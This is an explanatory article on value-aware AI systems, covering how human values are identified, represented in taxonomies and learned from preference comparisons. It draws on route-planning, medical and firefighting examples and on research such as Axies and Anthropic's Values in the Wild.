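# Value-aware AI: representing human values, errors in the representation, and adapting to users who weigh values differently

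## What a value-aware AI system is

A value-aware AI system is a computer system that has an explicit model of human values and can reason about how far its options promote each of them. The model describes what each value means in the system's field of work and how much it matters to the people the system serves. Researchers have tried the idea in road navigation, hospital care, firefighting and social media.

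A route planner is about the simplest case. Two travellers, Ana and Ben, want to drive between the same two places. The road through the city centre is quicker, but a car burns a lot of fuel in the congestion. The highway takes a little longer and uses much less fuel. Ana cares most about speed and Ben about fuel use, so a good planner will often send them different ways.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, base their definitions on a choice much like this one. A **value** is an abstract idea of what is worth pursuing, which guides behaviour and whose meaning depends on context. Here the values are efficiency and sustainability, and someone has to decide what each means on a road. Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023), in *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, illustrate this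 dependence on context with gender equality, which at work means equal pay and advancement for equal work and at home means an even split of the chores.

An **alignment function** turns a value's label into a score for how far an option promotes that value. For efficiency, the score could be negative travel time, so that a quicker road scores higher, and for sustainability it could be negative fuel use. Together, the two functions make up the **grounding**, the meaning of this set of values in this domain. A grounding can also be defined without numbers, as in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), which uses a set of rankings, one for each value.

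A **value system** is a person's overall ranking of the options, which results from the importance they give to each value. Researchers usually model that importance with weights that sum to one. Ana gives most of the weight to efficiency, while Ben gives most of it to sustainability.

Ana and Ben agree that the city road is quicker, that the highway saves fuel, and that time and fuel are the right things to measure. They choose differently because they weigh time and fuel differently. Ana puts speed first, but she can still choose the slower road. Under a weighted sum, a large enough saving in fuel can outweigh a small loss of time, even for someone who cares twice as much about time.

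Ana and Ben could also disagree more fundamentally, about what a value means. If Ben thought that sustainability also meant keeping cars out of residential streets and Ana did not, no change of weights would capture their disagreement. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume a shared grounding, in which everyone gives each value the same meaning, but admit that this will not always hold. Fairness, for instance, can mean balanced give and take to one person and an equal division of the workload to another.

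### Rewards, policies and comparisons

A drive is a sequential decision problem because the choice at each junction determines which choices come next. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains the standard terms with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the action is to switch the heater on or off. A **reward function** gives a numerical score for each action in each state. In this example, the score is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A **policy** is the rule for choosing the action, such as "heater on below 70, off otherwise". In reinforcement learning, a program finds a policy by trial and error, keeping the behavior that earns more reward over time.

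On the road network, the state is the stretch of road the car is on and the action is the next stretch to take. A value-aware planner needs a separate reward function for each value, such as one that penalizes each stretch for the minutes it takes and another that penalizes it for the fuel it uses. Adding up the time penalties along a route gives the route's alignment with efficiency. The planner then uses a traveller's weights to combine the two reward functions into a personal one, and an ordinary learning algorithm can find that traveller's policy. Usually no single policy is best for all travellers. The policies that cannot be improved on one value without doing worse on another are called the Pareto front.

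Most of what people care about is not as easy to measure as minutes or litres, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write down the reward function. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. They instead asked people for **pairwise comparisons**, judgements of which of two options is better. People watched two video clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one they preferred. One program fitted a reward function to their answers while another trained a policy on that reward function, and people then compared new clips of the improving policy. The team trained a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback.

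To get from choices to scores, they used the **Bradley–Terry model**, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one option to the other. If option A has score r_A and option B has score r_B, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If the city road has a score of 1.5 and the highway 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula predicts that people pick the city road 73% of the time. The prediction is 50% when the scores are equal and 95% when the difference is 3. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change the prediction, and a single score has no meaning by itself. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the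 other.

To learn from recorded choices, the program uses the formula in reverse, looking for the scores that would have made those choices most probable. Christiano and colleagues corrected the formula by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under the formula alone, people would almost never make mistakes when one option is far better, but real people still make occasional mistakes however obvious the answer is.

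Chatbots made the same method famous as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to respond to users' questions. They then collect human comparisons between answers and fit a reward model to them, commonly a language model modified to output a single number. Finally, they train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a modern language model.

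### Explicit and implicit values

A reward model of this kind contains values, but only implicitly. People chose the answers they preferred, each for their own reasons, and the fitting procedure combined those reasons into one score. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, the score stands for "whatever aspects of the response the annotator or feedback system is using", and the Bradley–Terry model is not a claim that human values are single numbers.

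Suppose 100 travellers compare the two routes, and 60 choose the city road, like Ana, while 40 choose the other, like Ben. The best-fitting scores then put the city road ahead by about 0.4, the difference that gives a 60% probability of choosing it. A planner that maximises this score sends all 100 travellers through the city centre. The score suggests a mild general preference for the city road, but perhaps none of the travellers has one, since 60 want speed and 40 want to save fuel. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes more generally that RLHF-style methods assume one reward function for everyone, although the people who supply the comparisons may differ.

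Fitting a separate score for each traveller would fix part of this, because Ben would get his highway. But his score would still not show whether he avoids the centre to save fuel or because he hates traffic lights. If he buys an electric car, only the second reason will still apply.

Value-aware systems can use the same formula and the same kind of learning. Researchers ask which route is better for fuel, then which is better for time, rather than which route people like better. They fit one reward function to each set of answers, then infer each person's weights from that person's choices. A representation of values can therefore be explicit even when it is learned rather than written by hand. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) distinguishes implicit methods, which rely on patterns in data, from explicit ones, which translate each value into a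 structure such as a utility function or a set of logical statements.

The first intended benefit is that the system can explain its choices. The planner can report that the highway takes Ben a few minutes longer but saves a good deal of fuel, and that it was chosen because of the weight he gives to fuel. This explanation describes the calculation that produced the choice, rather than a story made up afterwards. Rewards learned from general human feedback offer nothing comparable. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues observe that these rewards are mostly "not explicitly linked to specific human values or ethical principles".

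The planner is also easier to adjust. If Ana is on holiday and in no hurry, she can lower one weight without changing the planner's information about roads. And because Ana's and Ben's weights refer to the same two scores, someone can compare them to see how much the two people's priorities differ. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give this as a practical reason for assuming a shared grounding.

*Máquinas que saben lo que importa* (Sierra, 2026) adds uses in which the system makes no decision, such as checking whether someone's actions respect a set of values, or certifying that a process does. At two Barcelona hospitals, researchers have developed a "value compass" for doctors, who still make the decision themselves. It shows how far each proposed treatment respects or violates the four principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting the patient's autonomy, and justice.

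The drawback of an explicit grounding is that someone has to define each value, and people can interpret the same value differently. Tzeng and Dignum give the example of a polluting factory, which one person defends as good for the community because it brings jobs and another attacks as bad for the community because of the pollution. The system has to use one interpretation, and one that works today may be out of date in a few years. Even a definition that looks harmless can be disputed. In a simulation built on part of Shanghai's road network, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues scored faster roads as less comfortable, but many drivers would say the opposite about an empty motorway.

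Implicit methods have the advantage of avoiding this labour. People can often recognise good behaviour without being able to say what makes it good, and Christiano and colleagues designed their method for such tasks. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also raise a psychological objection, citing the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that fast intuition drives most moral judgement, with little deliberate weighing of values. They reply that the model need not copy how people think as long as it reproduces what they decide, but they call this a hypothesis that they have yet to test in real-world settings. The hypothesis seems safest for tasks like route choice, where a few measurable features separate the options. It is much harder to accept for open-ended conversation, where nobody could list the relevant values beforehand.

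### Where the idea comes from

Value awareness grew out of research on multi-agent systems, in which many programs interact, often on behalf of different people, and have to reach agreements. These systems rely heavily on norms, which are rules that make some behaviour more likely through rewards and punishments. Researchers who wanted the systems to behave ethically had often treated values as labels that a programmer attaches to actions. In 2023, Montes and colleagues objected that a program cannot reason with such labels. Starting from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, they proposed giving each agent its values as goals that it can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree. An agent could then judge a norm by its outcomes. They call an agent value-aware when it has an explicit representation of what its values mean in practice and can use those values to interpret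 the state of its surroundings.

Two of the four authors, Nardine Osman and Carles Sierra, have since developed the idea within VALAWAI, a project covering social media, social robots and medical decisions. Spain's national research council coordinates the project, and the European Innovation Council supports it with about €3.9 million. In *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, a CORDIS report on progress to March 2025, the project's researchers judged that aligning AI systems with curated data was not enough.

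The project started from a much more ambitious definition than the one Montes and colleagues gave. Its official description on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, refers to a component "performing the same function as human moral consciousness". Sierra, who coordinates the project, has since distinguished awareness from consciousness and kept only awareness in the definition. He considers a system aware of something, such as a value, if it has access to a representation of it that is coherent and free of critical ambiguities, and can express that representation in terms people understand. A route planner could meet all of these conditions without being conscious. Sierra presents the project's applications as proofs of concept and gives no measurements of how well they work.

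*Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) sets out a three-part programme for the field. The first part is to learn and represent human values, including the values of groups. In one ongoing study, doctors mark whether a treatment promotes, demotes or does not affect each of the four medical principles in patient cases, and an algorithm will then search for the formulas that best match their marks. The second part is to align both the decisions of individual agents and the norms that govern many agents with human values. The third is to explain the behaviour of both the system and people in terms of values.

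Researchers in the field have held a workshop every year since 2023, and the topics in VALE 2026's *Value Engineering in AI (VALE Track)* now include generative AI and AI with a physical body. Progress on the three parts has been uneven. Osman concedes that value-based explanation "remains underdeveloped", even though the ability to explain a choice is one of the main reasons for making values explicit.

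## Choosing which values to represent

Before a route planner can weigh speed against fuel use for Ana and Ben, someone has to decide that the model should include efficiency and sustainability. Researchers call this step **value identification**. It can draw on a psychological theory, a survey, a workshop, a collection of written opinions or a log of conversations, and it produces a set of labels, usually with a short definition of each. If the set has no label for scenery, the planner cannot learn that Ana is happy to drive ten extra minutes along the coast.

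Designers can choose values top-down, from an existing list, or bottom-up, from the people and situations the system will deal with. Many projects combine the two.

### General lists of values

Top-down work in AI often starts from Shalom Schwartz's 1992 theory of basic human values, which proposes ten values: self-direction (thinking and acting independently), stimulation (novelty and challenge), hedonism (pleasure), achievement (success by the standards of one's society), power (status and control), security (safety and stability), conformity (not breaking rules or upsetting others), tradition (respect for customs), benevolence (care for the people one is close to) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature).

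Schwartz arranged these values in a circle, with the last, universalism, next to the first, self-direction. Neighbouring values are compatible, so a year of travelling can serve both self-direction and stimulation. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict, and the same year does little for security or tradition. To measure the ten values, researchers ask people to rate specific items, such as equality or pleasure, as guiding principles in their lives. The scale runs from −1 (opposed to the value) to 7 (supremely important). Shahin, Hussain and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering*, count 58 such items and report tests of the theory in 82 countries.

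Moral foundations theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists, has a narrower scope and covers only the intuitions behind judgements of right and wrong. Its original version has five foundations, each paired with its violation: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, sanctity and degradation. AI researchers like it partly because it comes with tools. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) mention a questionnaire for people and a dictionary that lists words typical of each foundation, so that a program can count them in a text. The theory is of little use for a route planner, because hardly anyone treats the speed of a road as a moral matter.

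Psychologists have never settled on one list of human values. Shahin and colleagues compare six well-known models, ranging from Geert Hofstede's four dimensions of culture to Milton Rokeach's 36 values and including one that merges twelve earlier inventories. Some AI researchers compile their own lists. *Value Imprint* (2024), which presents a method for auditing the data used in RLHF, searched philosophy and science-studies journals for the phrase "human value" and assigned a value to each paper selected.

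A general list saves work, lets researchers compare results across domains, and gives designers a checklist of values they might otherwise forget. Schwartz's circle also includes a theory of which values compete. In principle, a system with data showing that a person puts self-direction first could make a rough guess about how much that person values tradition before asking.

General values are hard to apply when a system has to choose between two particular options. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022), in *What values should an agent align with?*, give the example of a public consultation on green energy. A policy maker could ask residents whether they put security before self-direction, but questions about landscape preservation and energy independence would probably be easier for residents to answer and more informative for the policy maker. Driving raises the same problem. Universalism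 covers the environment, social justice and equality, so a high weight on it does not settle whether the planner should save fuel or keep traffic out of a poor neighbourhood.

General theories can also miss terms that people use in daily life. *That's All Folks* (2023) argues that Schwartz's theory and moral foundations theory have this gap, so it collects more than 350 candidate "folk values" from lists on the web. But a longer list does not settle what each term means in a given job. According to *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2026), guidelines for AI too often describe values in non-specific language, and developers have to interpret them for the problem at hand.

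### Asking the people affected

Value sensitive design is a family of methods for taking human values into account throughout the design of a technology. Batya Friedman, who founded the approach, and her colleagues have catalogued 14 of these methods. In a value source analysis, designers distinguish the values the project officially supports from their own values and those of other people. In a value scenario, they write a story about the technology in use to bring out effects that a list of features would not show.

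The approach pays particular attention to indirect stakeholders, people who are affected by a system but never use it. For a route planner, these include the residents of a street that becomes a popular shortcut. They might name quiet or child safety as values, which a survey of drivers could easily miss.

Shahin and colleagues surveyed 51 solutions for building values into software and found that 31 help developers capture values from sources such as stakeholders. Only 14 of the 51 had tools that were even partly automated. Identifying values is also hard for stakeholders, because most people do not naturally think about their values and need something concrete to react to.

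Meetings can still identify a value that designers then use. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) describes design meetings for uHelp, an app for finding help from people in one's social network, such as someone to take over a shift at work or lend chairs for a party. Potential users named fairness as an important value. For a community of single parents, fairness meant that members should not keep asking for help without ever offering any.

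### Finding values in written opinions

Liscio and colleagues wanted to find context-specific values, which are defined for one context and apply to it. They wanted to draw on thousands of opinions but leave the judgement to people. In their method, Axies, a small group of annotators reads real opinions and judges which values lie behind them.

The opinions came from two Dutch consultations in the spring of 2020, in which people chose between policy options and could explain their choices. The consultation on lifting Covid-19 restrictions supplied 59,461 opinions, and the one on energy policy in the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân supplied 3,221. One person who wanted nursing homes to reopen to visitors argued that loneliness was deadlier than the virus. An annotator reading this might write down "mental health", with "loneliness" as a keyword.

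Nobody can read 59,461 opinions in an afternoon, so software chooses which ones to show. It turns each opinion into a vector of 768 numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It also computes a vector for each value $v$ that an annotator has written down, by adding the vectors of the name $n_v$ and the keywords $K_v$ and scaling the sum to length one:

$$M(v)=\frac{M(n_v)+\sum_{k\in K_v}M(k)}{\left\lVert M(n_v)+\sum_{k\in K_v}M(k)\right\rVert}$$

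The software then picks the opinion farthest from those the group has already seen and from the annotator's own values, so that opinion is likely to contain something new. Annotators stop when several opinions in a row add nothing to their list. On average, they worked for a little over an hour and found 11 values for Covid and 13 for energy.

In the second phase, the annotators combine their lists. The software shows them the two most similar values first, and they merge the pair, reword it or leave it alone. Finally, they write a defining goal for each value, which states what someone who holds it wants. Two groups of three did all this for both topics, taking up to two hours to combine each set of lists. The four final lists had between 9 and 14 values. The Covid values included economic security and mental health, and the energy values included landscape preservation and distrust.

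Liscio and colleagues then compared these lists with Schwartz's ten values. Two graduate students with a background in policy making rated how much it would help a policy maker to know citizens' preferences about each value. They did not know which list a value came from. For each topic, they rated the values found for that topic well above both Schwartz's values and those found for the other topic.

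Next, 72 crowd workers each used one list to label opinions from a sample of 100 per topic. They applied the context-specific values more often than Schwartz's and agreed more about which opinions expressed those values. With Schwartz's list, only two values reached at least fair agreement. But agreement was low for every list, a sign that values are hard to identify from a few lines of text.

Workers found Schwartz's general values clearer than the energy values, though not significantly clearer than the Covid ones. "Distrust" was rated least clear, probably because it was hard to guess from the name that its defining goal was that government and large companies should not solve citizens' problems for them. Ratings of how easily people could tell two values apart also fitted Schwartz's circle. On a five-point scale, the neighbours conformity and tradition scored 1.67, while self-direction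 and conformity, which lie on opposite sides, scored 5.

These results support using context-specific lists to label opinions within a debate, but the test favoured those lists because the 100 opinions came from the same collections in which the annotators had found the values. Liscio and colleagues did not test whether the lists predict people's choices, which matters more for a system that has to act on people's behalf.

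Another group might not arrive at the same list. Liscio and colleagues compared the two groups' lists by taking pairs of values, one from each list, and dividing the number of opinions that workers had labelled with both values by the number labelled with either. Every value overlapped with at least one value in the other group's list, but two values needed only one shared opinion to count as overlapping.

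### Values in conversations with a chatbot

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic used language models instead of people for most of the reading. They began with 700,000 anonymised conversations between users and the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in February 2025. A language model removed conversations that mainly called for facts, which left 308,210. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then described the values in each remaining conversation with labels of one to four words.

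The researchers defined an AI value as any normative consideration that appears to influence the chatbot's response. If a user complains about a job and Claude suggests ways to reshape the role, the label might be "personal agency", even if neither of them uses the phrase. The researchers counted a user's values only if the user stated them outright, partly to protect privacy, so more than half of the conversations had no human values recorded. They found 3,307 different AI values and 2,483 human values.

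A program grouped AI value labels with similar meanings into 266 clusters, then 26, then 5 top-level categories. A language model drafted names for the groups, and the researchers corrected them. The table gives each top-level category's share of all AI value occurrences.

| Category | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | getting things done well and efficiently |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | gaining, checking and organising knowledge |
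| Social | 21.4% | relationships, community and respect |
| Protective | 13.9% | safety, security and preventing harm |
| Personal | 11.1% | growth, self-expression and wellbeing |

All of Schwartz's and Rokeach's values seem to have an equivalent in this hierarchy. The main addition is the epistemic category. Few of the older lists that Huang and colleagues examined included anything like "logical coherence", but such values matter a great deal in a system that people use for thinking and writing. The researchers set the number of categories at five in advance, so it is not evidence of how many kinds of value exist.

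People reviewed the labels for 80 conversations and accepted 98.8% of the results for AI values and 93.8% for human values. But they saw the labels before making their judgments, and the team did not measure how much the reviewers agreed with one another. The labels also came from a Claude model analyzing Claude's conversations, which might have biased them toward helpfulness. Helpfulness was the most common AI value, appearing in 23.4% of the conversations.

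A record of the values a chatbot displays also doesn't show which values it should promote. The 3,307 labels include "sexual exploitation" and "amorality", rare values that the researchers used to spot possible attempts to bypass Claude's safeguards. Someone designing a value-aware system from such data would still have to decide which values to keep.

### Arranging values in a taxonomy

A system can store both general and specific values and record how they are connected. Osman and d'Inverno propose a **value taxonomy** for each high-level value, with general concepts at the top and conditions that a computer can check at the bottom. The taxonomy is a graph $V=(N,E,I)$. The nodes $N$ are either labels, such as "reciprocity", or properties, which are the checkable conditions. The edges $E$ run from more general nodes to more specific ones and never form a loop. The function $I$ gives nodes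 an importance, for instance from −1 (complete opposition) to 1 (highest importance), but can leave some nodes without one.

Properties can appear only at the bottom, and a node can have more than one parent. "Equal treatment", for example, makes both "social justice" and "equality" more specific. For uHelp, the taxonomy of fairness looks like this:

- fairness
  - reciprocity
    - balanced give and take
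      - *p₁*: members ask for help no more often than they offer it
      - *p₂*: members ask for help no more often than others choose them as helpers
  - fair treatment
    - balanced division of labour
      - *p₃*: volunteers do nearly equal numbers of tasks
    - fitting reward (no property yet)

The left-out property and the two versions of give and take reflect how a taxonomy grows. Osman and d'Inverno imagine a community that starts with *p₂*. Some members keep volunteering but nobody picks them, so the app stops them from asking for help, and the designers add *p₁* to give them credit for offering. The branch on fair treatment came from a real meeting with a community that supports older people. Its older members often need help without being able to give any, so balanced give and take went against the community's values. The community cared instead about sharing the work evenly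 among the volunteers.

Both communities can use the same graph with different importance numbers. Osman and d'Inverno set three conditions for the rule that combines these numbers. The order of the children must not matter, if all the children are equally important their parent must have that same importance, and raising a child's importance must never lower the parent's. An ordinary average meets all three.

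Suppose the single parents, having seen the new branch, give *p₁* an importance of 0.8, *p₂* 0 and *p₃* 0.7. Without the branch for *p₂*, reciprocity gets 0.8, fair treatment gets 0.7, and fairness gets their average, 0.75. The community for older people gives *p₃* 0.9 and the other two properties 0. Only the branch for *p₃* remains, so fairness also gets 0.9. The program has to remove irrelevant branches before averaging, or fairness would get (0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.45, although nobody in the community thinks it is only half as important.

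Stakeholders can discuss the labels, but engineers have to write the properties, and they can make mistakes. Osman and d'Inverno's formula for *p₁* requires the ratio of requests to offers to be greater than 1, so only members who ask for more help than they offer count as fair, but the paper's text describes the opposite. A written taxonomy at least makes such a mistake easy to find.

### How the list goes wrong

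The simplest failure is to leave out a value because nobody named it. At Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, researchers started from the four principles of medical ethics. *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) reports that cost efficiency, pain control and quality of life came up later, in conversations with the doctors. Without those conversations, a system could have scored every treatment on the four principles and given no sign that anything was missing. A system that strongly pursues its listed values may even sacrifice the missing one.

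Reading more opinions does not guarantee a complete list of values. Even when Axies annotators stop finding new values in a collection of opinions, they may have missed some because relevant people did not contribute to it. Liscio and colleagues point out that their Covid list comes from residents and may not capture the values of healthcare providers. A value can also be on the list but have no effect, like "fitting reward" in the uHelp taxonomy, which no property connects to anyone's behaviour.

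The same label can refer to two different ideas. If both uHelp communities tick "fairness", a survey will record agreement even if they mean different things by it. Privacy can mean being left alone or controlling what happens to one's data. "Authenticity", the most common human value in the Claude conversations, is less personal than it sounds, because it appeared most often when people were writing marketing material, fiction and job applications. More detailed labels help, such as those in Huang and colleagues' hierarchy, which separates "patient autonomy" from "learner autonomy".

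Too much detail causes the opposite problem, two labels for one idea. One group's energy list had "fairness", where the other's had "equal opportunities" and "regional benefits". If people spread their weights over all the labels, an idea with two labels may get too much weight. When crowd workers rated how easily they could tell pairs of energy values apart, they scored more than a fifth of the pairs below 3 out of 5.

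Finally, a list of values reflects the people who write it and the people whose data it draws on. The six Axies annotators were highly educated, lived in the Netherlands and were between 20 and 35 years old. They also read most of the opinions in machine translation. The conversations in *Values in the Wild* come from people who use Claude, and short English labels may fit other cultures badly. Automation does not remove the problem, because bottom-up methods can reproduce the cultural and social biases in their data (*Growth First, Care Second?*, 2026). Even members of the same profession can need different lists. Osman and d'Inverno found the values of firefighters in Costa Rica and Catalonia to be "categorically different".

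## Giving a value a measurable meaning

A route planner cannot score routes on "sustainability" from the label alone. It needs an alignment function that calculates how well each route satisfies that value. Designers can write this function by hand, or a program can learn it from people's judgements.

### Measures written by hand

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues score the city road and the highway on two values, measuring efficiency as negative travel time and sustainability as negative fuel use.

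| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|
| City road | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 |

Both measures leave things out. The researchers understand efficiency as falling with cost and rising with pleasure, but they measure it by time alone to keep the example simple, so a toll road scores the same as an equally fast free one. The fuel figure is an average for each type of road, so a driver who accelerates hard between traffic lights gets the same score as one who coasts. It also doesn't account for who breathes the exhaust.

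"Twice as important" has no definite meaning until the units are fixed. Suppose a traveller cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability. The city road scores 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the highway 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4, so the highway wins narrowly. If the designer records fuel in a unit twice as large, both sustainability scores halve. The totals become −4.6 and −4.8, and the city road wins, although only the unit has changed.

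Osman and d'Inverno check whether volunteers on uHelp, the app for finding help, share the work evenly by comparing the actual distribution of tasks with a perfectly even one. They accept any difference below a threshold, which an engineer has to pick. The measure counts every task equally, so an afternoon of moving furniture counts as much as a five-minute errand.

### Why watching good behaviour is not enough

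For many values, nobody can write down a convincing measure. A designer might instead find someone who acts in line with the value and use inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program looks for a reward function that would make that person's observed behaviour the best choice.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this approach with a situation in which an expert can take action *a*, *b* or *c* and always chooses *a*. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 would explain that choice, but so would 3, 1 and 2, or any other scores that rank *a* highest. The program therefore can't learn how *b* compares with *c*, however many of these choices it observes.

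The gap matters when *a* is unavailable, for instance because of roadworks, or when *a* does badly on some other value. In both cases, the system has to choose between options that the expert never took.

Asking people whether *b* is better or worse than *c* fills in the order of the two, but not the distance between them. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 give the same order as 100, 2 and 1. A system that weighs values against each other needs the distances, so the researchers ask how much better one option is than the other.

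### Learning from graded comparisons

The program learns each value separately. Its data for a value $v$ consist of pairs of trajectories, which are whole sequences of situations and actions, such as complete drives. With each pair $(\tau,\tau')$ comes a number $y$ between 0 and 1 for how strongly the first trajectory beats the second on that value. The number is 0.5 when they are equally good and approaches 1 when the first is far better. If $A_v$ is the true alignment function, then

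$$y=\frac{e^{A_v(\tau)}}{e^{A_v(\tau)}+e^{A_v(\tau')}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, but $y$ is a degree of preference rather than the probability of a choice. The city road scores 0.8 lower than the highway on sustainability, so $y$ is 0.31.

A neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$ then scores every step of both trajectories. Adding up the steps gives two totals, $\hat R_\theta(\tau)$ and $\hat R_\theta(\tau')$, and the same formula turns them into a predicted degree of preference:

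$$p_\theta(\tau,\tau')=\frac{e^{\hat R_\theta(\tau)}}{e^{\hat R_\theta(\tau)}+e^{\hat R_\theta(\tau')}}$$

Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the answers in the dataset $D$:

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(\tau,\tau',y)\in D}\Big[y\log p_\theta(\tau,\tau')+(1-y)\log\big(1-p_\theta(\tau,\tau')\big)\Big]$$

An untrained network might score the two roads equally on sustainability, which gives a prediction of 0.5 and a loss of 0.693 for this pair. Training lowers the city road's score relative to the highway's until the gap reaches 0.8 and the prediction reaches 0.31. The loss is then 0.619, the lowest possible value for this pair. It can't fall to zero because the target is 0.31 rather than 0 or 1.

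The method assumes that the alignment of a whole trajectory is the sum of the scores of its steps. This holds for fuel, because the fuel used on a trip is the sum of the fuel used on each stretch. It is less obvious for a value like respect, where the order of events can matter.

### How much of the true scores the method recovers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove three propositions about this procedure. Proposition 1 is that the learned scores equal the true ones plus a constant, provided the network can represent the true scores and training reaches the lowest possible loss. Every prediction then equals the answer in the data, so the gap between two learned scores equals the true gap. If the data compare A with B and B with C, all three scores are off by the same amount.

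The chain of comparisons has to connect all the trajectories. If people compared city routes only with city routes and country routes only with country routes, the two groups' scores could be off by different constants. Comparing a city route's score with a country route's would then be meaningless.

Proposition 2 shows that adding such constants, even different ones for different values, doesn't change the choices of a traveller with fixed weights. Neither does multiplying all the scores by the same positive number. For example, if every route's time and fuel scores were multiplied by ten and five were then added to every fuel score, each traveller would still choose the same route. But the multiplier has to be the same for every value. In the example above, halving only the fuel scores reversed the choice of road.

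These results cover only trajectories that appear in the data. Proposition 3 extends them to new trajectories when the true score is a weighted sum of $p$ known features and the network has the same form. The unknowns are then the $p$ weights and the constant. Each trajectory supplies one equation, so comparisons among $p+1$ trajectories are enough to recover the reward function exactly, provided that no equation follows from the others.

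If the features are fuel, discomfort and time, four routes and the six comparisons among them would be enough. In practice, designers rarely know whether the score has this simple form or which trajectories to pick, so they need many more comparisons.

### The answers people would have to give

The guarantees rest on the strong assumption that the answers are graded and consistent with one another. Suppose someone finds route A slightly better than B and B slightly better than C, and both answers are recorded as 0.73. Each answer corresponds to a score gap of 1, so A must score 2 higher than C, and the answer comparing A with C has to be 0.88. If the person says "slightly better" for that comparison too, no set of scores can match all three answers exactly.

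Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest an easier method when such precise answers are unavailable. People rate each trajectory on a scale, say from 1 to 5, and the program uses the ratings in the formula instead of the true scores. A one-point difference then gives 0.73, and a four-point difference gives 0.98.

This assumes that a point is worth the same for every value. If people use the whole scale for fuel but only rate comfort between 3 and 4, the learned fuel scores will be more spread out, and fuel will count for more in any weighted sum. Proposition 2 does not allow this uneven stretching.

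The paper also mentions combining simple judgements from several people into one $y$. But the share of people who give the same judgement measures how widely they agree, not how large the difference is. If everybody can see that the highway uses less fuel, 100% will say so, even if it saves only a few drops.

### Two simulated test beds

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulated worlds where they knew the true scores. In Firefighters, an agent deals with a fire in a high-rise building. The agent can evacuate people, contain the fire, attack it aggressively, prepare equipment, find out more about the building, or change floors. The 1,200 possible states differ in features such as the intensity of the fire, the number of people present and the firefighter's health.

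The two values are professionalism, which means following good firefighting practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible even under hard conditions. A hand-written set of rules scores each action on both. Some of its entries are:

| Action | Situation | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate people | fire at level 4, building poorly known | 0.2 | 1.0 |
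| Contain the fire | fire burning | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Attack the fire | equipment ready | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Attack the fire | equipment not ready | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Prepare equipment | equipment not ready | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Update knowledge | building poorly known | 1.0 | −0.5 |

An action that leaves the firefighter incapacitated scores −1 on both values.

Roadworld, the simulation based on part of Shanghai's road network, has 714 road segments and uses the values of sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The penalty for a segment is its length times a fixed rate for its road type. A residential street has rates of 20 for fuel, 1 for discomfort and about 67 for time, while a primary road has rates of 12, 30 and about 14. The roads have unlimited capacity, so the congestion that made the city road wasteful in the earlier example cannot occur.

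Software generated 10,000 pairs of trajectories in Firefighters and 7,000 in Roadworld, and computed each graded answer from the true scores. After training, the researchers drew 1,000 random pairs and combined the values with various weights. The learned and true groundings gave the same trajectory the higher score in 98.7% to 99.5% of cases in Firefighters, depending on the weights, and in 100% in Roadworld. The researchers counted two trajectories as tied if their scores were within 0.04, which affected fewer than 7% of the comparisons. The learned groundings were also good enough to estimate individual agents' weights in the same two worlds.

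The network's perfect result in Roadworld came on an easy task. Its inputs were each segment's fuel, discomfort and time penalties, so to learn sustainability it only had to put all the weight on fuel. Firefighters is a better test because the same action can score well in one situation and badly in another. Even there, the researchers limited the network's outputs to between −1 and 1, the range of the true scores.

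Simulated judges also avoid most of the difficulties of asking people. They can grade thousands of pairs without fatigue, their grades are always consistent, and they all apply the same definition of "professionalism". Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it is still unclear how far their results apply to real data, and they warn that a program trained on a poor dataset could learn accidental patterns as part of a value's meaning.

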